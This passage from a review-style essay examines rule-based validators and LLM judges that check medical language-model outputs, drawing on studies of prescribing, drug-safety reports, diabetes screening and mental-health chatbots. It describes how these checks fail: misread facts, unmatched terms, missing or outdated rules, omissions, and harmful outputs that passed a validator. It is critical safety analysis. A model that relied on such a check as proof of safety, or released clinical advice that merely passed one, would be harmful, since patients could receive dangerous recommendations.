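Both amounts are for NSSC with the same index and filter, but with different language models and prompts. The more expensive setup used about four times as many tokens, and each token cost about 22 times as much. The ratio therefore reflects what GPT-4 cost compared with GPT-3.5 at the time, not the cost of adding rules or a veto. Even the more expensive setup cost less than three cents per term, although García-Barragán and colleagues warn that the total could grow considerably if a hospital processed its whole database.

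The delay has a similar cause. NSSC took 2,502 seconds to work through the benchmark, nearly six seconds per term, compared with 154 seconds for BioFalcon and under four seconds for the fastest rival. In a separate test, the search for all 438 terms took 137 seconds, so most of the delay came from waiting for OpenAI's servers. The authors suggest running the model locally or storing each link so the system doesn't look up the same term twice.

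### A threshold that never touches the answer

AMG-RAG, the system by Rezaei and colleagues, answers multiple-choice questions from medical exams with GPT-4o-mini. It applies a confidence threshold to items from its knowledge graph, not to the answer. Each medical term in the question starts with a confidence of 1, and the system multiplies this by the score of every link it follows. Suppose a link from a disease in the question to a drug scores 0.9, and a link from that drug to a side effect scores 0.8. The drug then has a confidence of 0.9 and the side effect 0.72. With a threshold of 0.75, the system includes the drug in the material for the answer and leaves out the side effect.

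The model then writes a line of reasoning for each term, combines these into an answer and attaches a confidence score. The algorithm's last step returns the answer regardless of the score. The algorithm takes a maximum number of iterations as an input, but no step uses it. The review may list the system under cyclic verification because of this input and because the paper describes the pipeline as iterative. The review cites the paper under a title that begins with "Agentic" instead of "Adaptive", so there may be another version with different details.

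The threshold would make a poor veto even if it were applied after the answer. A language model scores each link from 1 to 10 by how closely the two things are related. The acne drug isotretinoin and pregnancy are closely related because the drug harms the fetus. A high score for that link would not show whether a recommendation to take the drug during pregnancy is safe.

A language model also writes the graph, using search results, so the graph is not independent of the kind of system it is supposed to support. One sample link connects botulism with myasthenia gravis, a different disease that also causes muscle weakness. The stated relationship is "Directly related as it is the target concept", which gives no medical information. The language models that reviewed the graph rated this link 9.2 out of 10, and the medical experts rated it 9.5. Physicians did help elsewhere by pointing out patients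 who shouldn't take two heart drugs that the graph had linked correctly, and the team added those contraindications.

The literature search clearly affects the score, which is 73.9% with articles from PubMed, 70.6% with Wikipedia and 67.2% with no search. It is harder to tell whether the graph matters, because the paper doesn't test GPT-4o-mini with the same articles as ordinary text. The articles alone could explain the whole difference between the best and worst of these scores. On a second set of about 4,000 exam questions, the system scored 66.3% and Meditron-70B, the review's comparison model, scored 66.0%. This is a relative gain of about half a percent, compared with the 5% the review took from the first set.

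### Checking facts from imaging reports

*Neuro-symbolic AI for auditable cognitive information extraction from medical reports* comes closest to a test of rules that check a model. Prenosil and colleagues took 206 consecutive reports of PET/CT scans, which combine two kinds of imaging, from patients with prostate cancer. GPT-4 extracted 26 facts from each report, 5,356 in all, and an expert system verified these against medical rules and produced the final labels. The researchers then compared the system with GPT-4 alone and with physicians on three questions:

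| Question | GPT-4 alone | Physicians | GPT-4 with the expert system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the patient qualify for a study? (F1) | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Has the cancer come back? (F1) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| What is the PSA level? (correct values) | 96.6% | 98.1% | 100% |

PSA is a blood protein that doctors measure to follow prostate cancer. Both sides of the comparison use the same language model, so this is the fairest of the four studies in that respect.

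The review used the first row, which gives a relative gain of 58.7%. The second row would have given 5.3% and the third 3.5%. Using either of those rows instead would have lowered the median for iterative validation, as reconstructed from the review's table, from 40% to 13%. All three rows come from the same system and the same reports, so the choice of question alone changes the review's main result by a factor of three.

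The first question, whether someone qualifies for a study, is also the one where delegation could help most. Answering it usually means combining several facts according to fixed criteria, which a rule engine does reliably once it has the facts. GPT-4 alone had to both find the facts and combine them. Its F1 of 0.63 could mean anything from finding only 46% of the eligible patients with no wrong inclusions to finding all of them with more than half of its inclusions wrong. In each case, some of the errors may have come from combining the facts, the step the expert system took over.

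The PSA question requires hardly any combining, so it probably gives a better idea of what checking contributes. GPT-4 alone got about 7 of the 206 values wrong, the physicians about 4 and the combined system none. This improvement is plausible, since rules can often catch a number that can't be a PSA level or doesn't fit the rest of the report, but it is much smaller than 58.7%. The perfect score also doesn't rule out future errors, since a system with a true error rate of 1.4% would get all 206 reports right about one time in 20.

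Physicians provided the right answers, and another reviewer settled disagreements between them and the system without knowing which answer came from which. This sensible procedure evidently led the reviewer to rule against the physicians in some cases, since they scored below 100%. It can't find errors that the physicians and the system shared, because those never reached the reviewer.

All three questions are about a report's contents or what follows from them, not about what to do for the patient, so Prenosil and colleagues recommend their system for extracting data for clinical research. Its results are relevant to the extraction step of a safety layer, but they don't show how well rules detect a bad treatment recommendation.

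One result does involve a clear veto. The team planted two reports that still contained information identifying the patient, and the system intercepted both, preventing the transfer of sensitive data. Gorenshtein and colleagues describe this as "100% of de-anonymization attempts", which wrongly suggests a series of attacks meant to uncover patients' identities. A filter that missed three in ten such reports would still catch both about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

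The review adds that GPT-4 alone failed to prevent these attempts. If the danger was that identifying data would reach an outside model, GPT-4 could not have prevented it, because the data would have arrived before GPT-4 read the report. This kind of check has to run before the model does. It doesn't involve judging whether the model's answer is right, so even blocking every such report would be little evidence of how well the rules can reject bad medical advice.

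## How have rule checks performed in prescribing, screening and mental health?

ProCDS and the system by Prenosil and colleagues worked on risk labels and facts from reports. Other teams have put rule checks around prescriptions, screening reports and chatbot conversations, where the output is closer to what a patient will do or receive. None of these teams followed patients to see whether the checks prevented harm. A study at an online pharmacy came closest, counting errors that pharmacists caught before the medicine left the pharmacy. The others mostly measured agreement with a guideline, a source document or the researchers' own rules.

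### Medication directions at Amazon Pharmacy

When a prescription reaches Amazon Pharmacy, a technician retypes the prescriber's directions in plain language, and a pharmacist checks them. A small error can be fatal, for example if a patient takes methotrexate daily instead of weekly. If the pharmacist finds an error and sends the prescription back, the pharmacy records a near-miss. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MEDIC, a system that suggests the wording to the technician.

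MEDIC gives its language model a small job. Hand-written rules first clean up abbreviations and typing errors. A small model then marks the parts of the direction, such as the verb, dose, route and frequency. A program fills gaps from a catalog of medicines and assembles the sentence, but it stops and suggests nothing if it finds any of five problems:

- A part contradicts the catalog, such as "apply" for a tablet.
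- The model found several values for the same part.
- There is a dose but no verb.
- There is no frequency.
- There is no dose for a tablet or capsule.

This is a veto followed by abstention. MEDIC doesn't ask the model to try again, and the technician types the directions unaided.

Pais and colleagues first tested MEDIC on 1,200 past prescriptions. Reviewers counted the suggestions that would have led to a near-miss if a technician had used them. One rival was T5, an older language model that the team had trained on 1.5 million pairs of directions and that had no safety checks. Amazon kept the actual error rates confidential, so the paper gives only ratios. If MEDIC's total is set at 100, the results look like this (the 93 follows by subtraction):

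| Near-misses, relative to MEDIC | MEDIC | T5 without checks |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which MEDIC made a suggestion (about 80%) | 100 | 58 |
| Cases in which MEDIC stopped (about 20%) | 0 | 93 |
| All cases | 100 | 151 |

T5 did better where both systems answered. MEDIC did better overall only because its checks stopped it from answering in the cases where T5 made most of its errors. T5 made roughly 4 to 14 times as many errors per prescription in those cases as in the rest. The range is wide because Amazon rounded the 20% figure to the nearest multiple of 20. T5's confidence score did not help identify those cases because it stayed high when the model was wrong.

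The table also contains something close to the on-off comparison that the studies behind the 40% figure lack. If the pharmacy had used T5 but shown its suggestions only when MEDIC's checks passed, near-misses would have fallen from 151 to 58, or by 62%, with the same model and answers. The checks would have done this by screening out difficult prescriptions, without examining T5's answers. However, the ratios are imprecise (the 95% interval for the 58 runs from 33 to 92), and the comparison counts a case without a suggestion as free of errors, although a technician still has to type it and may get it wrong.

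Pais and colleagues then put MEDIC into live use. Near-misses involving directions fell by 33% from the previous period, when the pharmacy used an older system that combined rules with machine learning. Technicians also received suggestions 18% more often, so a system that can withhold suggestions doesn't necessarily make fewer than the one it replaces.

This is the best evidence so far from routine work, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the five checks, because the model, the catalog and the rules all changed together. Other things may also have changed between the two periods. Near-misses are an imperfect measure of safety because they include only the errors that pharmacists notice, so the count would also fall if neater directions made pharmacists less watchful. The study did not measure how many errors reached patients or whether anyone came to harm.

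MEDIC can also compare the technician's finished text with the prescriber's original and flag differences. It flagged 95.1% of a set of past near-misses. Because that set contained only errors, the test could not measure false alarms. Pais and colleagues also acknowledge that performance in live use differed.

### Hard and soft checks on drug-safety reports

Drug companies collect reports of suspected side effects from many countries, and safety staff search them for new dangers. In *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024) used a language model to turn Japanese reports from the drug company GSK into English narratives. They added hard checks, which give a yes-or-no result, and soft checks, which give a score indicating how likely an error is.

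Their hard check compares the drug names in the two texts, using a dictionary that links brand names to generic ones. If a name appears in only one text, the case leaves the normal process, and software or a person has to correct it. Hakim and colleagues treat a wrong drug name as a "never event", a hospital term for an error so serious and preventable that it should never happen.

The check matches names exactly, so it doesn't recognize misspellings and would pass an invented drug whose name contained a typing error. The main test used drug errors that reviewers had found in a random sample of 20 cases. Even a perfect result on so few cases would fall far short of proving a claim of "never".

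One soft check works on whole documents. It measures how far a new document lies from the side-effect reports the model has seen before, and it can discard or flag one that looks out of place, such as an encyclopedia article. The other works on single words or parts of words. It uses entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its bets:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to each possible next token. If the model gives two drug names 50% each, H is 1. If it gives one of them 99%, H is 0.08. A reviewer can then concentrate on the words with high scores. But a low score doesn't show that a word is correct, because a model can be confident and wrong, as T5 was at Amazon. This is a good reason to use a hard check for drug names, where a program can compare the two texts directly.

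*Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (2026), a systematic review, suggests that narrow tasks such as screening directions for errors are the most practical place to start. These tasks have structured reference answers, so people can verify the results. Both the pharmacy project and the GSK project fit this description, and neither uses rules to decide which drug a patient should get.

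### What happens when no clinician can take over

Checking a model with rules is harder when it gives open-ended advice. Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, applied the same rule layer to five models, from small open ones to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The layer checks the format of each answer, whether it includes the required content, whether the model stayed within its authority and used its software tools properly, and whether its answers are consistent. It can pass an answer, send it back for repair, block it or refer the case to a clinician.

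The team tested each model on two sets of 200 scenarios, once with a clinician available and once without. With a clinician available, the layer replaced any output it couldn't approve with a message to consult a provider, and at most 6% of the outputs that users saw broke a rule. Without a clinician, users saw the answers that the layer couldn't repair, and 0% to 50% of the outputs they saw broke a rule, depending on the model.

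Most of that spread came from how well each model repaired its answers when asked. Qwen 7B, a small model, often produced answers in a broken format, and fewer than 10% of its repairs succeeded, compared with 75% to 96% for Sonnet 4.5, Gemma 4 and Llama 8B. A hospital therefore can't assume that regeneration will work with its model just because it worked with another.

The low violation rates with a clinician available are limited evidence of safety, because they count only problems that the layer's own checks can detect, and the layer withholds outputs in which it detects them. In a larger test with Llama 70B on 2,935 scenarios from three hospital sites, the violation rate was 0.0%. An emergency physician then reviewed 50 of the outputs without knowing what the layer had decided. Of the 30 that the layer had allowed, 5 were potentially harmful, and 2 of those could have been catastrophic.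 The errors included a misread laboratory result, a missed neurological emergency and an unsuitable drug.

The rate is imprecise because it comes from one reviewer and 30 answers (the 95% interval runs from 7% to 34%), but even 7% is far from zero. The physician also rated 20 outputs that the layer had intercepted. None was harmful and all lacked critical information, as expected, because the physician was rating the message that had replaced the model's answer. The review therefore can't show how many of the blocks were false vetoes, where the blocked answer was right.

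### A screening report that the rules may only annotate

*DIASENTINEL* (Shueh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at a hospital in Taiwan that estimates a patient's risk of developing type 2 diabetes within a year. A language model then writes a report with recommendations from the American Diabetes Association's guideline.

Four rule checks compare the risk score, laboratory values, trends and guideline citations in the report with the underlying data. If the report describes fasting glucose as rising but the record shows it as stable, the doctor sees both versions side by side and can accept or override the finding. In a fifth check, a language model assesses whether the cited guideline passage supports the recommendation. The validator has no veto because its checks can neither change the report nor hold it back.

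| Check | Planted errors caught | Correct items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Four rule checks | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Language model on guideline support | 16 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

All of these cases were constructed, and each rule check had only three planted errors, too few to establish how often it catches errors. The rows also can't show that rules are better checkers than models, because comparing two numbers is much easier than deciding whether a passage supports a recommendation.

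Three of the model's four misses were answers of "uncertain", which the program was written to treat as a pass. Flagging those answers would have raised the catch rate to 19 of 20, though it might also have caused some false alarms.

Unusually, DIASENTINEL has data on what later happened to real patients, but these data test the risk model, not the rules. About 300 patients in the evaluation developed diabetes within the year. The model had rated roughly 190 of them as high risk and the other 110 or so as medium or low. A report that correctly copies one of these medium or low ratings still passes all four rule checks, because they compare the report only with the system's own data.

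### A guideline that marks its own exam

Acute cholecystitis is an inflammation of the gallbladder. Ekingen and Ucdal (2026), in *Performance Comparison of a Neuro-Symbolic Large Language Model System Versus Human Experts*, wrote 30 multiple-choice cases about it and related conditions and gave them to a neuro-symbolic system and to 30 specialists in Turkey:

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| System | 96.7% (29 of 30) |
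| General surgeons | 82.3% |
| Gastroenterologists | 78.7% |
| Emergency physicians | 71.0% |

The system's rules and the standard for correct answers both came from the Tokyo Guidelines 2018. The instructions to its language models also included the guideline's main criteria, while the physicians could not look anything up. Ekingen and Ucdal acknowledge that this favors the system and that the scores reflect adherence to the guideline rather than better medicine in general. No patients took part, so the study can't show whether the system would help patients recover faster or have fewer complications.

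It also leaves few questions for the rules to decide. Two models, Gemini 3.0 Flash and GPT-5.2, answered each question independently, and the rules applied when the models disagreed. The models agreed on 27 questions and were right on all of them, so the rules can have decided at most two of the 29 right answers. Each model alone must have scored at least 90%, which is higher than the average of any physician group.

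The rules rejected two bad candidates. One graded a case as mild although the patient's white cell count met the criterion for moderate disease, and the other recommended immediate surgery for a patient who was too unstable for it. The system's one wrong answer passed the rules. It recommended early surgery for a man with diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease, but the expert panel wanted to drain the gallbladder first. His surgical risk was borderline, and the guideline's rules are clearest for patients whose risk is plainly low or high.

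The paper reports a total of 172 errors for the physicians, but its counts for the three groups are 87, 64 and 53, which add up to 204. The group averages match 204.

### One patient's eye records

The system in the smallest study comes closest to a validator that checks each fact separately. In *Explainable multimodal AI and neuro-symbolic clinical decision support system*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026) processed 24 documents about one patient with age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the retina. A language model extracted fields such as the diagnosis, the treated eye and the billing code. The system then used 37 rules to accept, flag or reject each field.

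The rules give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. In an example from the paper, a note records disease in the right eye and an injection in the left. The rule that the two sides must match scores 0.12, and the system blocks billing for the injection until someone corrects the record. The score doesn't show whether the model misread the note, the doctor mistyped it or someone injected the wrong eye, but all three are worth checking.

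The model's fields matched the experts' annotations in 59 of 60 clinical items and 29 of 30 administrative ones. The rules found inconsistencies in 8 of the 24 documents, such as a missing medication lot number. One passage of the paper gives this as 3.4% of documents, but the correct figure is 33%. Some of the same records had been used to develop the rules, and the published agreement statistics for the annotators still contain unfilled placeholders. Wang and colleagues present the work as a feasibility test for documentation and billing, with no role in diagnosis or treatment. The study shows little beyond the fact that the parts can run together on real documents.

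### Four requirements for a mental-health chatbot

The most informative comparison of rules with an alternative comes from a mental-health study of October 2026. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, built a layer that checks a chatbot's reply to a single message. The researchers drafted the rules from published guidelines, and two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology corrected and finalized them. The reply has to meet four requirements:

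- In a crisis or a conversation about self-harm, it must contain 988 or 911, the US numbers for the crisis line and the emergency services.
- If the problem is at least moderately severe, it must suggest a licensed medical or mental-health professional.
- It must not give a dose or instructions for taking a medication that it names.
- In a conversation about self-harm or disordered eating, it must not give a numerical target or approve of the behavior.

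If only the referral is missing, the layer adds a line to the reply. For any other violation, it replaces the reply with a prepared message. It doesn't ask the chatbot for a new answer.

The rules need 16 facts about each exchange. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, extracts 15 of them, including the level of distress and whether the reply names a medication. A simple text search finds out whether the reply contains 988 or 911. The rest is fixed logic. Four of the facts are crisis signals, such as a mention of lethal means, and two are grades for distress and for impairment in daily life:

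severity = crisis, if any crisis signal is present; otherwise the higher of the two grades

crisis-number violation = (severity is crisis or the topic is self-harm) and (no 988 or 911 in the reply)

Suppose a user in moderate distress mentions hurting herself but gives no crisis signal. The chatbot answers kindly and suggests a therapist, but doesn't give a crisis line number. The suggestion meets the referral requirement for moderate distress. However, replies about self-harm must also include a crisis line number, so the layer replaces the reply.

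Lyu and colleagues used the program Z3 to prove seven properties of these rules. Z3 searches for a combination of facts that would break a property, and if none can exist, the property always holds. One property is that a conversation about disordered eating never triggers the crisis-number requirement unless its severity reaches crisis. The team also checked all 393,216 valid combinations of facts to confirm that each leads to exactly one outcome. The proof is used to maintain the rules and doesn't run during conversations. When a clinician edits a rule, Z3 can check within seconds that the edit hasn't broken something else. Lyu and colleagues emphasize that Z3 can't establish that the 15 extracted facts are true.

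### The same rules, applied by a model judge

A language model can also check replies against the rules directly. Lyu and colleagues gave the same Llama model the full text of the rules and had it judge the same 294 conversations. The two methods agreed on the outcome in only 104 of them (35%).

| | Rule layer | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with 988 or 911 flagged for lacking a crisis number | 0 of 65 | 55 of 65 |
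| False crisis alarms, by the trainees' labels | 39 of 81 | 23 of 81 |
| Missed crisis violations, by the same labels | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Replies blocked in plainly benign conversations | 22 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Outcomes that changed when the model's answers were sampled more randomly | 37 of 294 | 30 of 294 |
| Time per conversation | 14 seconds | 4 seconds |

The first row is the judge's worst result. It misapplied the rule even though the same model, when used as an extractor, detected a recognized crisis resource in 54 of the 55 cases. Letting the judge explain its reasoning hardly helped, since it still flagged 54 such replies. The comparison is slightly uneven because the layer gets this fact from a text search and the judge doesn't, but a judge given the rule should be able to find a three-digit crisis number without one.

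The judge did clearly better on false alarms. The layer raised 39, few of which came from its policy of treating any fact the extractor can't determine as the more dangerous possibility. When the researchers treated those facts as harmless instead, only 2 of the 294 outcomes changed. Most of the false alarms must therefore come from facts that the extractor reported without enough evidence, or from rules that are broader than the trainees' own labels. The trainees agreed with each other on whether the crisis-number check was relevant in 80 of 94 messages.

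During the project, a trainee decided that self-injury without suicidal intent should also require a crisis number, and the team added this trigger to the rules. The addition changed the layer's verdict on 42 of the 294 conversations. The judge received the same new text but raised no crisis-number violation in 36 conversations where the new trigger was the layer's only reason to raise one. This result is easy to misread as the judge failing to follow its instructions.

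The layer's figure of 42, however, depends on which facts it received. The team had also reworded the questions for the extractor, and with the facts from the earlier wording, the same new trigger changed only 5 verdicts. Nobody has established that the 36 conversations concerned self-harm, and the trainees' labels suggest that the extractor detects self-harm too often. Lyu and colleagues therefore describe the 36 as a difference between the methods, not as failures of the judge.

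### The case for symbolic validators

People can trace a validator's errors to their cause and fix them. On a separate set of 500 harmless but sensitive-sounding health prompts, Lyu and colleagues found that their layer blocked 16% of replies after the revision, up from 6%. They tested the old facts with the new rules and the new facts with the old rules, and traced nearly all of the increase to the reworded questions. In 56 conversations, the new wording led the extractor to answer the question about acute distress in the wrong format, and the cautious default treated each of these answers as a crisis. A team can fix that question without changing the rest of the system.

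The judge raised 106 alarms about replies that supposedly encouraged harmful behavior. The researchers examined 20 of them and found that 19 of the replies contained neither a numerical target nor any approval. Letting the judge give reasons cut the alarms to 35, so the prompt clearly mattered, but nobody could look up which part of the judge's reasoning had changed.

A validator also lets clinicians keep control of the policy. A trainee's written decision about self-injury became one extra condition, and Z3 confirmed that the exception for disordered eating still held. A hospital that adds a sentence to an LLM judge's instructions has no comparable way to prove that the judge will treat all other cases as before, and can only test a sample of them.

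A program can check some facts without judgment, such as whether a drug name, a laboratory value or a phone number exactly matches its source, and this takes very little computation. The checks in DIASENTINEL and the GSK project do this. Using a model for the same comparison only adds a chance of error.

### The case for model judges

The judge in the mental-health study raised fewer false alarms than the symbolic layer, missed no more violations and took less than a third of the time. These figures matter most to the chatbot's users, because documenting a verdict doesn't help them if it is wrong. The layer let only 56 of the 500 replies to the sensitive-sounding prompts reach the user unchanged, and Lyu and colleagues conclude that it isn't ready for real users.

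The validator also relies on the same model as the judge for 15 of its 16 facts. Splitting one judgment into 15 questions gives the model 15 chances to make a mistake, and the validator's outcomes changed slightly more often than the judge's when the researchers sampled the model's answers more randomly. The increase from 6% to 16% came from a change in a prompt, even though the validator's rules were formally proved.

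Rules can also miss the intent of a statement. Under the fourth requirement, a chatbot that tells someone with an eating disorder that 1,200 calories is too low counts as giving a numerical target, even though it is arguing against one. The trainees knew this and kept the strict reading. A judge with more freedom could tell the difference, and could also notice dangers that no rule covers, such as the missed neurological emergency in the study by Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran. There is some evidence that a second reader of this kind helps. In the Stanford NOHARM tests, answers improved when a strong model reviewed another model's work, and *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (2026) cites a crossover study in which a model and a physician together caught more medication errors than either did alone.

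*MedGuardBench* (2026) argues that a safety check should depend on the individual patient rather than a fixed rule. Models trained to use a patient's profile were 12 to 20 percentage points more accurate than models trained in the same way without it, and they raised far fewer false alarms. This supports using specially trained models as judges more than ordinary ones, which barely used the profile. The comparison did not include rules, which can also depend on the patient, as the kidney dose limit does.

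Llama 3.3 is an old model, and a newer one would probably be both a better judge and a better extractor, so progress in models isn't a reason to prefer one approach over the other. The current results favor a division of labor like the one in DIASENTINEL, where a program compares the numbers and a model assesses the meaning. In the mental-health study, adding a text search for 988 and 911 would have removed all 55 of the judge's most embarrassing errors.

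## Which errors does a symbolic layer fail to catch?

A validator passes an answer when it finds no broken rule, so a dangerous answer that breaks none can get through. In the invented example of 1,000 patients, these answers were the 2.3% of released answers that were still wrong. That rate combines errors with different causes, some much easier to fix than others.

Gorenshtein and colleagues counted how many of their 21 studies reported each of five problems:

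| Problem | Studies | Example or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that lagged behind the evidence | 8 | A liver-disease system used a fixed knowledge graph while research moved on |
| Text linked to the wrong concept or to none | 7 | "Liver gunk" matched nothing |
| False statements that got past the constraints | 6 | "Sepsis caused by exercise" |
| Cost and delay | 5 | Computing expense limited use |
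| Dependence on a threshold | 4 | A badly chosen cut-off lost correct results or let in wrong ones |

These numbers show how many papers mentioned a problem, not how often it happened, and a team that never looked for a problem would not have reported it. The table also has no row for missing rules or for omissions, which are probably the two largest gaps. The sepsis example seems to come from a system that only parsed the model's output, so nothing in it could have rejected the claim.

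### Right rule, wrong facts

Suppose a patient's note reads "warfarin stopped in May for surgery, restarted in June", and the extraction step records only that she stopped taking it. The model then recommends ibuprofen for her knee. The validator has a rule against combining ibuprofen with warfarin, because together they can cause serious bleeding. But the extracted facts list her as no longer taking warfarin, so the validator passes the answer.

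In *CPUNeSy*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) designed a system around this weakness. It treats every fact that a language model extracts as a proposal. The model reads the source twice, and the system abstains if the two readings disagree. The system also rejects any proposal that asserts a conclusion only the rules may draw, such as "high risk". A program then derives the answer from the accepted facts and records the steps in what the team calls a certificate.

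Li and colleagues tested the system on 1,100 medical calculations, among other tasks. It checked that each extracted value had the right type and unit and that both readings matched, then did the arithmetic exactly. With one language model, it answered 78.0% of the questions and got 92.9% of those right. With another, it answered 66.6% and got 95.2% of those right. About 61 wrong answers with the first model and 35 with the second therefore passed every check. The most likely cause is the one Li and colleagues list for this task, which is that the model extracted a wrong value in the correct format. They warn that a model can misread a clinical note even when the later inference is verified.

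More readings would not remove this kind of error. Let β be the share of questions that the model tends to misread in the same way every time. For k independent readings and a majority vote, Li and colleagues prove that the probability of releasing a wrong answer lies between two limits:

β × (1 − e^(−2k(½ − σ)²)) ≤ error ≤ β + e^(−2kδ²)

Here σ (less than ½) is the largest chance that a single reading escapes the shared mistake. On all other questions, a reading is right with probability at least ½ + δ. As k grows, both exponential terms shrink to zero and the error rate approaches β. Repetition removes random slips but not consistent misreadings, which a note like the one about warfarin could easily produce.

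Rechecking the facts against the source helps somewhat. On a set of questions about legal contracts, 252 wrong answers from one model passed the agreement test. A further check by a language model withheld 63 of them, along with 51 correct answers. With the other model, it withheld only 8 of 128 wrong answers, along with 14 correct ones. The language model that rechecks the facts may repeat the original misreading.

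Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, measured how much a fixed set of rules suffers when its inputs get worse. Their rules sort lung-cancer patients into treatment scenarios, using facts that a small language model extracts from the record. The team removed parts of the extraction process one at a time and left the rules alone:

| What the rules received | Agreement with the clinicians' plans |
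|---|---|
| Structured facts, with a program calculating the cancer's stage | 67.0% |
| The same without the stage calculator | 65.3% |
| Also without a separate step for reading the stage | 54.5% |
| A free-text summary and a stage predicted by the model | 24.7% |

The clinicians' plans are an imperfect standard, since a doctor may have good reasons to depart from a guideline. A larger model would also presumably extract the facts better. But the fall from 67.0% to 24.7% is entirely due to the inputs, and most of it came at the last step, when the rules were applied to free text.

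The mental-health layer with the formally proved rules has the same dependence. When Lyu and colleagues reworded the questions for their extractor, it raised fewer false crisis signals but recognized only 83.3% of the messages in which the trainees considered a crisis number relevant, down from 94.4%. (These percentages fit 15 and 17 messages out of 18.) The layer assumes the worst about any undetermined fact, but that doesn't help here because a misread fact counts as determined. Lyu and colleagues state that their verdicts rest on one extractor and one version of its prompt, and that they haven't shown that any verdict holds for another extractor or prompt. A hospital that changes its extraction model should therefore test the whole layer again, even if every rule stays the same.

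### Words that match no code

Even a correctly read phrase has to match a code before a rule can use it. Doctors use slang and abbreviations that no vocabulary lists in full. Suppose a note describes severe liver disease as "liver gunk", and the model recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a diabetes drug that some guidelines advise against in severe liver impairment. If "liver gunk" matches no code, the symbolic layer has no record of the liver disease and doesn't apply the rule against the drug.

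The effect of a missing fact depends on how the program treats it. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model Using Large Language Models*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) turned British cancer guidelines into a logic program that makes the closed-world assumption, which treats any fact the program doesn't have as false. This is reasonable for an airline timetable, where an unlisted flight doesn't exist, but a diagnosis may be missing from a medical record because the patient doesn't have the disease, because nobody has looked for it, or because someone wrote it down in words the program didn't recognize. Gupta and colleagues say that a practical system would need clinicians to help distinguish these possibilities.

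The program can detect when a phrase matches no code, and it can return "cannot tell" if its designers have provided for that. A wrong match is harder to detect. For example, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis or for mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. If the program picks the wrong one, the code is still valid, so the program continues and checks the recommendation against the rules for a disease that the patient doesn't have.

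### Missing and outdated rules

The symbolic layer had a kidney rule only for the invented antibiotic, so it passed any dose of any other antibiotic. The doctor sees the same result as when a dose has been checked and passed.

Patients with several diseases are especially likely to fall into such gaps, because specialists write their guidelines one disease at a time. In *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, Xie and Du examined 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors and found 2,442 pairs of rules that conflict only in patients who meet the conditions of both. For example, one rule recommends the drugs for people with type 2 diabetes and moderately reduced kidney function, while another excludes anyone whose low blood pressure is causing symptoms. A validator that contains only the first rule will approve the drugs for a patient who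 has all three conditions.

Evaluations can easily fail to detect missing rules, especially if the correct answers used for scoring come from the same rules, as they probably did in Tan and colleagues' sleep apnea study. An independent reader is more likely to find a gap. For example, an emergency physician noticed a missed neurological emergency among the answers that Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran's rule layer had allowed.

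A validator could show these gaps by reporting how many rules applied to an answer, for example "passed, 6 rules applied". If no rule applied, "not checked" would be more accurate than "passed".

Rules also go out of date, which was the most common complaint in the review. Many doctors once recommended daily aspirin to people who had never had a heart attack or stroke, but later trials found that for most older adults the risk of bleeding outweighed the benefit. A validator whose rules predate those trials would pass aspirin for a healthy 75-year-old every time, and could show exactly which rule supported the decision. Among the SGLT2 guidelines, Xie and Du found 37 pairs of rules with opposite advice for the same patients. For people on dialysis, one rule is to continue the drug and the other is to stop it. They suspect that such pairs reflect different versions of a guideline or different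 readings of the evidence. A validator that holds only one rule of a pair will pass any answer that agrees with that rule. Giving each rule an expiry date, after which it returns "cannot tell", would at least flag old rules, although someone would still have to pay to update them.

### What the answer leaves out

Most validators look for errors in what the model wrote, so they can miss what it left out. In the Stanford NOHARM tests, a validator that caught every harmful recommendation but no omissions would have left more than 80% of the severe errors in place. Wu and colleagues point out that an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks just like a complete one.

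A second benchmark, the preregistered *IatroBench* (2026), found the same imbalance. It scored six models separately for harm from omissions and harm from wrong actions. The models' average scores ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 for omissions and did not exceed 0.61 for wrong actions. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for wrong actions. Claude Opus was both the grader and one of the six models, and it had the lowest omission score, so the ranking of the models is less trustworthy than the overall pattern.

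A completeness rule lets a program detect an omission. One example is "if sepsis is suspected, lactate must be ordered". Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a high level of lactate in the blood can be a sign that organs aren't getting enough oxygen. The validator works out which actions the rules require for this patient, extracts the actions that the answer recommends, and compares the two:

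missing actions = required actions − recommended actions

If the answer doesn't mention lactate, the result is a violation, and the error message can name the missing test.

A rule that requires a test "if sepsis is suspected" can fail when the validator relies on the model's answer to determine whether sepsis is suspected. Suppose a 78-year-old is feverish and confused, with a blood pressure of 88/50, and the model diagnoses a bladder infection and recommends antibiotic tablets. The answer doesn't mention sepsis, so the rule doesn't apply and the answer passes. This version of the rule catches a forgotten test but not a missed diagnosis, which is more dangerous. A better version would use the temperature, blood pressure and confusion in the patient's record to determine whether sepsis should be suspected.

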